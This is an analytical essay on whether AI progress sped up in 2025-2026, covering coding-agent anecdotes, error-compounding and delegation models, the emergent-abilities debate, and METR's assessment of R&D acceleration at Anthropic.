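The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest case for continuous progress. The best models solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2024, about 40% late that year and over 60% by the update. In the year before the update, the leading time horizon rose from 18 minutes to more than two hours.

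"Steady" is better read here as describing gains that kept coming, without a stall or a single dominant leap. It can't mean the historical pace, because going from 18 minutes to GPT-5's 137 takes nearly three doublings, and doubling every seven months would have produced fewer than two in a year. Ryan Greenblatt's review in August had reached a similar view, that progress was somewhat above the old trend. The update does no curve fitting, and percentages that start near zero could not show a change of pace anyway.

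Bengio and colleagues also give reasons why someone using these models might have noticed smaller gains than the scores suggest. Models reproduced text from SWE-bench Verified word for word in up to 35% of cases, compared with 18% for similar tasks elsewhere, a sign that they had seen some of the problems in training. On a programming benchmark designed to avoid this, the best reasoning model, working without tools, solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Models succeeded less than 40% of the time on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service.

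In their companion article, Bengio and colleagues describe how quickly people get used to new AI abilities. Reasoning models were a novelty in January 2025 and unremarkable by October, and advances that would once have startled people got only a brief mention in product updates. This habituation makes steady progress feel slow, but it cannot explain why, a few weeks later, many programmers felt that progress was fast.

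### Winter: coding agents that suddenly worked

Simon Willison, a programmer who helped create the web framework Django, tests most new models. On 4 January, Willison (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 felt like an inflection point, at which models get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line" and much harder coding problems suddenly open up. Willison's post on 24 November 2025, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5, did not announce a turning point and was partly about how hard it had become to evaluate new models.

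Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, went further in a February 2026 statement collected by Willison. He said that, with "a number of asterisks", coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Willison also collected a statement from Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic, who found Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than coding models only months older. Woolf had given them tasks that would have taken him months by hand, such as rewriting a large machine-learning library in another programming language. Paul Ford, a former head of a software consultancy, wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code had suddenly got much better in November, and that it could now run for an hour and produce whole websites that were flawed but credible.

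These accounts disagree on the date. Ford says November and Karpathy says December. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) places both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in November, as Willison's January post had done, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Willison's later summary instead credits GPT-5.1, which did come out in November. Latent Space's *WTF Happened in December 2025?* (2026) makes the opposite mistake, placing two November models in December. People were evidently dating a change in their own work and crediting it to the models released closest to that time.

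Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had used coding agents heavily for six to nine months. His article *Claude Code Hits Different* places the jump at least a few weeks after Claude Code began using Opus 4.5. If the model was the same throughout, its release cannot explain the timing. Lambert suspected that a small change to the product had led to large gains, "real (or perceived)".

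Other explanations also fit a delay. Fowler thinks the Christmas break reinforced the change, because people who had been too busy to experiment now had two free weeks. Someone who had last tried an agent in February, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tried again at Christmas with Opus 4.5 would have seen ten months of progress at once, with a time horizon about five times as long. In LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026), the engineer Liz Fong-Jones adds that users had learned to work with the models and that the tools around them had improved.

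The holiday explanation works less well for Willison and Lambert, who had used agents all year. Willison accepted that the holidays contributed to the excitement, but told LeadDev that the models had changed too. They could now call tools for hours without getting worse, which Willison attributed to reinforcement learning on code.

One technical change that autumn could have had an abrupt effect. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job eventually fills it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November, to prune its record of the work as it approached the limit and then continue, so jobs that had failed for lack of room could finish. But Claude Code already did something similar, so this change can't fully explain the apparent jump.

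### Programmers who noticed little

Not everyone noticed a jump. One programmer asked Opus 4.5 to build a note-taking app, first from a detailed specification and then from a loose one. He or she saw almost no change since August and had to find most of the bugs by hand. Another programmer, working on a program of a million lines, found the same model clearly better. It converted about 2,000 lines of tests to a new format with little guidance and made far fewer mistakes than its predecessor had.

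Lambert thought agents were much easier to use on new projects than inside large existing programs, but the opposite was true in these two cases. The difference may come from how precisely each task was defined. Old code specifies exactly what the converted program must do, while a description of an app in ordinary English leaves most decisions open. Both programmers considered the model a tool that still needed supervision.

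Nobody counted how many users felt a jump. People who are amazed are more likely to write about it than people who see no difference, so the published accounts probably overstate how widespread the change was. Programmers are also poor judges of how much AI tools help them. Obsolete mentions a METR experiment in which programmers thought the tools were helping, but the tools appeared to slow them down.

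### Forecasts made before the year began

Predictions written down in advance avoid some of these problems, because nobody can adjust them afterwards. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so some respondents knew of its results and others did not.

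Survey respondents' combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The leading AI companies earned about twice what respondents expected, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. One respondent, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence and registered predictions on 13 December 2024, was somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

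If AI had made a large unexpected leap in 2025, the benchmark forecasts should have been too low, and they weren't. This test has limits, though. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the survey's organisers, describes the survey as tracking a view of the future in which AI comes to automate AI research. Respondents interested in that scenario may have correctly expected an acceleration. Also, only five of the questions were about benchmarks, and none of them covered whether programmers would hand over their work.

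The AI Futures Project published a scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. By its own grading, OpenAI's revenue came in slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion about four months later than the scenario predicted, and AI sped up software research less than the scenario assumed. Progress in 2025 was fast, but somewhat slower than some of the boldest forecasters had described.

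Older forecasts look much worse. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks to humanity and about shorter-term questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. The group included specialists and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Models scored well above their expectations on MMLU, a set of competition mathematics problems and a test of reading long texts. The full study found the two groups about equally accurate across all subjects, so the superforecasters' larger error on AI did not reflect poor forecasting in general. Together, the two surveys suggest that most of the surprise came before 2025.

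The mathematical olympiad of July 2025 produced the year's most celebrated result. The contest has six problems worth 7 points each. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, up from 28 and a silver for Google's 2024 entry. Bengio and colleagues report that several models reached gold level, each solving five of the six problems.

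The difference between silver and gold was one problem, and gold had started at 29 points in 2024. Medals depend on thresholds, so a small gain in the underlying score can change the label and sound like a change of class. The conditions are better evidence of the advance than the score is. In 2025 the model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the 4.5 hours that human contestants get.

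### How small errors multiply

Long tasks have a similar threshold. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each step has a chance p of success, the chance of finishing the task is pⁿ. The middle column of results shows this chance for a 50-step task.

| Success per step, p | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.995 | 95% | 78% | 8% |

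Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts errors by four-fifths, though it looks like a minor gain. On a 10-step task, an already usable model gets better. On the 50-step task, a model that nearly always failed now succeeds more often than not. On a 500-step task, the model still fails almost every time. Three people using the same two models for tasks of different lengths could therefore honestly report a small gain, a breakthrough and no change.

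By itself, this usual explanation for why smooth progress feels sudden is too weak. Cutting errors by four-fifths takes 2.3 halvings. If errors halve every four months, roughly the pace at which time horizons doubled in 2025, the climb from 8% to 61% takes nine months, which is slow enough for regular users to notice it happening.

The autumn of 2025 allows a more direct check. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the measured time horizon grew by a factor of 1.5 on METR's newer tasks. In the chain model, the horizon is roughly proportional to 1 / (1 − p), so errors per step fell by a third and a success rate of P became P^(2/3). The largest gain this can produce at any task length is 15 percentage points, from 30% to 45%. METR's older tasks give a factor of 2.1, which raises the largest possible gain to 27 points, from 24% to 51%. The horizons are uncertain, but these gains are much smaller than the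 change Karpathy described, from agents that didn't work to agents that do.

The chain model also leaves out repairs, which an agent can make when it runs its own tests and catches a mistake. If it repairs a fraction r of its errors, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 0.95 and four out of five errors repaired, this is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and success on 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%, although the model makes as many mistakes as before. Better software around the model could produce this change overnight, for example by running the tests after every edit. Latent Space mentions research suggesting the opposite effect, in which one wrong tool call makes another more likely.

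### The decision to hand over a task

Users add a threshold of their own, because they either delegate a task or do it themselves. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Giving it to an agent costs 30 minutes of instructing and checking, and if the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the job. With a success rate of P, the expected time is

30 + 60 × (1 − P) minutes

which is less than 60 only if P is above 50%. At 45% delegation takes 63 minutes on average, so a sensible programmer writes the code. At 60% it takes 54 minutes, and the same programmer delegates every job of this kind. The share of work done by the agent goes from nothing to everything, while the time saved is 6 minutes in the hour.

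A change to the product can change the success rate at which delegation starts to save time, even if the model stays the same. If clearer reports from the agent cut the instructing and checking to 20 minutes, that rate falls to 33%. This would fit Lambert's suspicion. It would also fit Fong-Jones's point about users, since people who have learned to write good instructions also spend less time on them.

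A whole class of problems can open up at once, as Willison describes, only if many tasks lie near the limit of what agents can do. If a programmer's tasks range from minutes to weeks, agents will take them over a few at a time. The account is plausible, and it explains why an incremental model could surprise experienced users, but it is untested because nobody has measured how working programmers' tasks were distributed around that limit in late 2025.

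### An earlier dispute about sudden abilities

Researchers had argued about the same mechanism in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On certain arithmetic problems, for instance, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved steeply.

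In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the steepness came largely from the scoring. Most of the reported cases used rules that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model must get all five digits of a sum right, and its chance of getting each one right is p, its score is roughly p⁵, which stays low for a long time as p increases and then rises steeply. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, performance rose smoothly with model size. Wei and colleagues had themselves mentioned that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement.

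Some of the sharp turns may still be real, despite the critics' arguments. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests, models stayed at the level of guessing until their pre-training error fell below a certain value, even when the scoring allowed partial credit. But both sides were plotting ability against a model's size or training, and a sharp turn on that axis becomes a sudden change over time only if developers cross it between one release and the next.

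Partial credit is the right measure for predicting the next model, but the critics' point also has a practical limit. An employer who needs a working program gets little from one that is 98% correct, so the strict score is the relevant one for that purpose, even if it rises steeply.

### When a threshold makes a step change

A steep rise is not enough to make a step change. Raising p to the 50th power is a smooth change of scale, so it cannot create a jump. If p improves gradually, success on long tasks also improves gradually, though faster in the middle. Monthly tests would show a steep climb, and calling it a step change would be wrong even if people who tried the model twice, a year apart, were astonished.

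A yes-or-no rule, by contrast, can turn gradual improvement into a real jump, as it did for the Atlantic crossing record. Similarly, the share of programming that people hand to agents could jump above its earlier trend while the models improve at their usual rate. That would be a step change in the use of AI, and an important one for employers and programmers, but not in its capability. It would give no reason to expect the next model to be further ahead than usual.

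Willison's sentence, read literally, fits this case, since he describes the models as getting only "incrementally better". Karpathy's makes the stronger claim that there was a jump in what the agents could do. To support that claim, the new models would have to score well above the level predicted for that date by earlier results on the same test, and the test would have to have been fixed before the autumn. An improvement in the surrounding software would also count if the claim is about the whole agent rather than the model inside it.

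## Whether a second speed-up began in October 2025

Programmers noticed a leap in AI capability in November or December 2025. A year later, METR dated a speed-up to almost the same time, using benchmark scores rather than impressions. Its evidence covers only Anthropic, whose models seem to have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Epoch AI's public index, which covers all developers, shows no change of pace that autumn.

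### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

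METR mainly used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which included scores for some unreleased models. Since October 2025 these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR limits the conclusion to well-specified tasks and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the 95% interval, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the noise in the scores.

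Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

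Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures for one of the company's leading indicators. The agreement between the two estimates adds little evidence, because both come from Anthropic's data.

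### The difference between 1.9 and 1.4

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The first is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, so part of the later rise would only correct for that, and 1.9 would be too high. The second is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the rivals' scores would be a poor guide to the real pace of progress, and 1.9 would be the better estimate.

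A different baseline is enough to produce the whole gap between estimates of the speed-up. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR's line through Anthropic's recent scores rises by about 29 points a year. That is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 15 points a year, but only 1.4 times an earlier pace of 21. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how fast AI was improving before October 2025.

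### How one company can speed up while the record does not

The table uses Epoch AI's scores for individual models to make a similar comparison on the public index. It gives each company's best public score on three dates and the average pace between those dates, in points a year.

| Company | 1 March 2024 | 30 September 2025 | 9 June 2026 | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 150.0 | 161.7 | 15 | 17 |
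| Anthropic | 126.5 | 146.9 | 162.5 | 13 | 23 |

Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of 1.7, while OpenAI's hardly changed. Google's best score rose by only about 13 points a year in the later period. Anthropic began that period 3 points behind OpenAI and ended it slightly ahead. While it was behind, its faster progress could not raise the industry record, which counts only the leading model. A large speed-up at Anthropic is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's straight line from September 2024 to June 2026.

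Mythos Preview was likewise about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend but less than six weeks ahead of the industry's. Epoch AI has not published a score for it, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* mentions a conversion of Anthropic's figures that puts it at about 161 on the public scale. Epoch AI's trend line stood at 159.5 on the day the model was announced. Todd had guessed that the two indices disagreed because Anthropic's contained more agentic tasks. A commenter replied that both comparisons used the same scores from Anthropic and differed only in the other models on the chart.

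The factor of 1.7 depends heavily on the last model, Fable 5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 157.7, only 12 days earlier. If the later period ends with Opus 4.8 instead, Anthropic's pace is 16 points a year, or 1.3 times the earlier pace.

The blogger nostalgebraist goes further in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now includes a reply to METR's assessment, and argues that each company sped up once. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. On this view, the pace of the industry as a whole did not double twice, and Anthropic's speed-up may have come from the same large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI's, a year later. Many people credit coding agents for the second speed-up, but nobody gave that explanation for the first, when agents were still too weak to have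 caused it.

One difficulty for this view is that Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It scored 7.5 points higher than the company's best model from four months earlier, so Anthropic was evidently using the method by then. But over the next seven months, Anthropic's best score rose by only 5.1 points, a rate of less than 9 points a year. This would be consistent with Anthropic having adopted the method but not yet used it on a large scale.

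METR saw Anthropic's figures for training computation and, according to Lorica, is confident that faster growth in computation does not explain the acceleration. This counts against the simplest form of nostalgebraist's argument, but Anthropic could still have caught up by learning to use its computation better.

Anthropic's catching up cannot explain the difference between the two measures for much longer. Fable 5 put the company in the lead in June 2026, so if Anthropic has kept up its new pace and releases its best models promptly, the public record must now rise faster too. At 28 points a year, twice the old rate, the record would have risen from 162.5 in June to about 176 on 3 December. That is just above the 90% band around Epoch AI's line, which reaches 169 on that date and has an upper limit of 175. At 1.4 times the old rate, the record would be about 172, which is inside the band.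 Half a year is therefore barely long enough to detect a doubling and too short to detect the smaller speed-up.

### Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

The speed-up that Anthropic measured with Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on where the trend was split. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for both extremes. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a split at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year with a split at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

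An invented series shows why the later split gives the larger ratio. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and scores rise by 1 point a month. The first six models score 100, 102, 104, 106, 108 and 110. The seventh scores 117, which is 5 points above the trend line. The table measures the new pace from the model at the split to the seventh model.

| Score of the model at the split | Months to the seventh model | Gain | New pace divided by old |
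|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 8 | 13 | 1.6 |
| 106 | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |
| 108 | 4 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 110 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |

The surplus is 5 points in every row, but a later split spreads it over fewer months. For a single jump with no change in the underlying pace,

ratio = 1 + jump / (old pace × time since the split)

Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier line. If the pace stayed at the earlier 15.6 points a year, the formula gives a ratio of 2.0 for the split at Opus 4.5 and 3.2 for the split at Opus 4.6. This check is rough because Anthropic fitted lines to its models instead of joining two points. But one jump would produce most of the range from 1.86 to 4.28 without any lasting change of pace.

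As time passes, a single jump has less effect on the ratio of the new pace to the old. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the 5.8-point Mythos jump would raise the ratio only to about 1.4 a year after an October 2025 split. METR's ratio of 1.9 corresponds to 13 or 14 extra points over that year, more than twice the Mythos jump, so if it is right, something else must also have happened. If the all-developer figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth, the jump could account for nearly all of the speed-up.

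### Other measurements of Mythos Preview

METR's time horizons cannot show whether Mythos Preview was a jump. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours two months before Mythos Preview. From there, the horizon would have reached 16.6 hours by 7 April if it had doubled every 131 days, METR's trend since 2023, or 14.6 hours if it had doubled every seven months. Both figures are well inside the interval.

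The result counts against the highest forecast, 87 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had reached that figure by converting the jump in index points into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Todd had expected about 40 hours, which is within the interval, and thought the 80% horizon would be the more useful test. On that measure the change looks small. AISI calculates that including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time of METR's 80% horizons from 4.2 months to 4.0.

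Later models have been no easier to measure. METR had no time horizons for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when it last updated its list in May. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The evidence for a break is stronger in cybersecurity. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and it found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than that trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests cannot measure how far above the trend it was.

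AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview completed a second attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

Two companies beat the cyber trend within a few weeks, which makes a fluke at Anthropic less likely. This does not settle whether the pace changed, because both companies could have made a large one-time gain. Mythos Preview also improved between two versions, which shows that progress can continue inside a company without a new model appearing on anyone's chart.

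### A jump and a steeper slope

Anthropic's unreleased models are the main evidence for more than one jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the public models' scores on their own. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models' scores don't fit that explanation, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

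dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a mixture also fits well. In this version, the scores jump at Mythos Preview and then rise at 1.63 times the earlier slope. Starting the new slope ten weeks after the model became available, to give researchers time to make use of it, raises the figure to 1.69. dprkay suspects that the speed-up was around 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

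These fits are exploratory and depend on which models are included. The error bars are very wide, and dprkay concedes that the pattern could be noise. Mythos Preview also belongs to a larger and more expensive class than Opus, so a line that runs through Opus models and then switches to Mythos models mixes progress over time with a change of size. When dprkay left the Mythos class out, the Opus models still rose steeply, by 34.8 points a year. That pace can't last, because Opus would soon overtake the larger models. Training Opus on the outputs of Mythos may have given it a temporary boost.

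### Whether AI caused the speed-up

If AI now does much of the work of improving AI, faster progress could lead to further acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Mythos Preview itself is poor evidence for AI-driven research. Anthropic called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", in a passage that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes. The company had interviewed the people involved, but would not publish the details. Todd weighed four explanations for the model's lead:

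- It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after falling behind.
- Anthropic could have increased its training computation by an unusual amount. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as the company's earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large.
- Models could be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that carry over to tasks of any length.
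- AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd found the first two most plausible. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the year's acceleration, but dprkay points out that this may refer only to the slope, so a larger training run could still explain the jump.

METR's two judgements about causes are hard to reconcile with a single faster line. A ratio of 1.9 means roughly 13.5 extra points a year. If AI is now responsible for 80% of that, it contributes about 11 points and everything else about 3. But in late 2025 other causes probably contributed more. For the line to have stayed straight, their contribution must have shrunk about as fast as AI's grew. This is possible, because a one-time improvement in method eventually stops adding gains, but the public evidence does not show whether it happened.

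### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the argument in three steps.

Progress comes from more training computation and from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. For example, if each source originally supplied half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

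Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In a simple economic model (Cobb-Douglas) that gives labour and experiments equal weight,

pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments)

With the same computation, doubling the pace of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates that labour would have to increase by a factor of about 10, so researchers would have to do everything, from thinking to typing, ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally put the benefit of their internal models at a factor of about 12.

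Such reports have met with scepticism before. In an informal survey in the spring, with 130 responses, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold acceleration of labour very unlikely. Todd cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.6-fold acceleration, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2.

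Anthropic used an even stricter conversion than Cotra, estimating that doubling overall progress would take a factor of about 40, roughly ten times the benefit its staff had reported. If that is right, even a factor of 12 is too small to explain METR's result. Cotra's model requires a much smaller factor, so part of the dispute is about how strongly research depends on computation.

Kwa (2026) estimates the speed-up from code output rather than from how much faster people feel. It starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line is worth as much as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. But AI may simply write longer code, and others at METR disagree with the estimate.

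The second is a pilot experiment described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for training a model, and METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain between models released four months apart. But the pilot tested only one task, which had a clear score, and it had no group working without AI.

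### What forecasters made of METR's finding

The AI Futures Project took METR's figures as its main reason for expecting much faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. The sum is simple:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November 2026. All the update's authors now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They estimate that progress at the recent pace would reach that point by the end of 2027, even without further acceleration.

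Cotra worries that the acceleration could compound, with each faster generation of models speeding up the next. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was.

A result this unlikely under a model is a reason to doubt the model, but also to check the result. The figure of 1.7 depends on both the 80% share and the ratio of 1.9. With the ratio of 1.4 that METR found for all developers, the same calculation gives 1.3, the top of the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected for the year.
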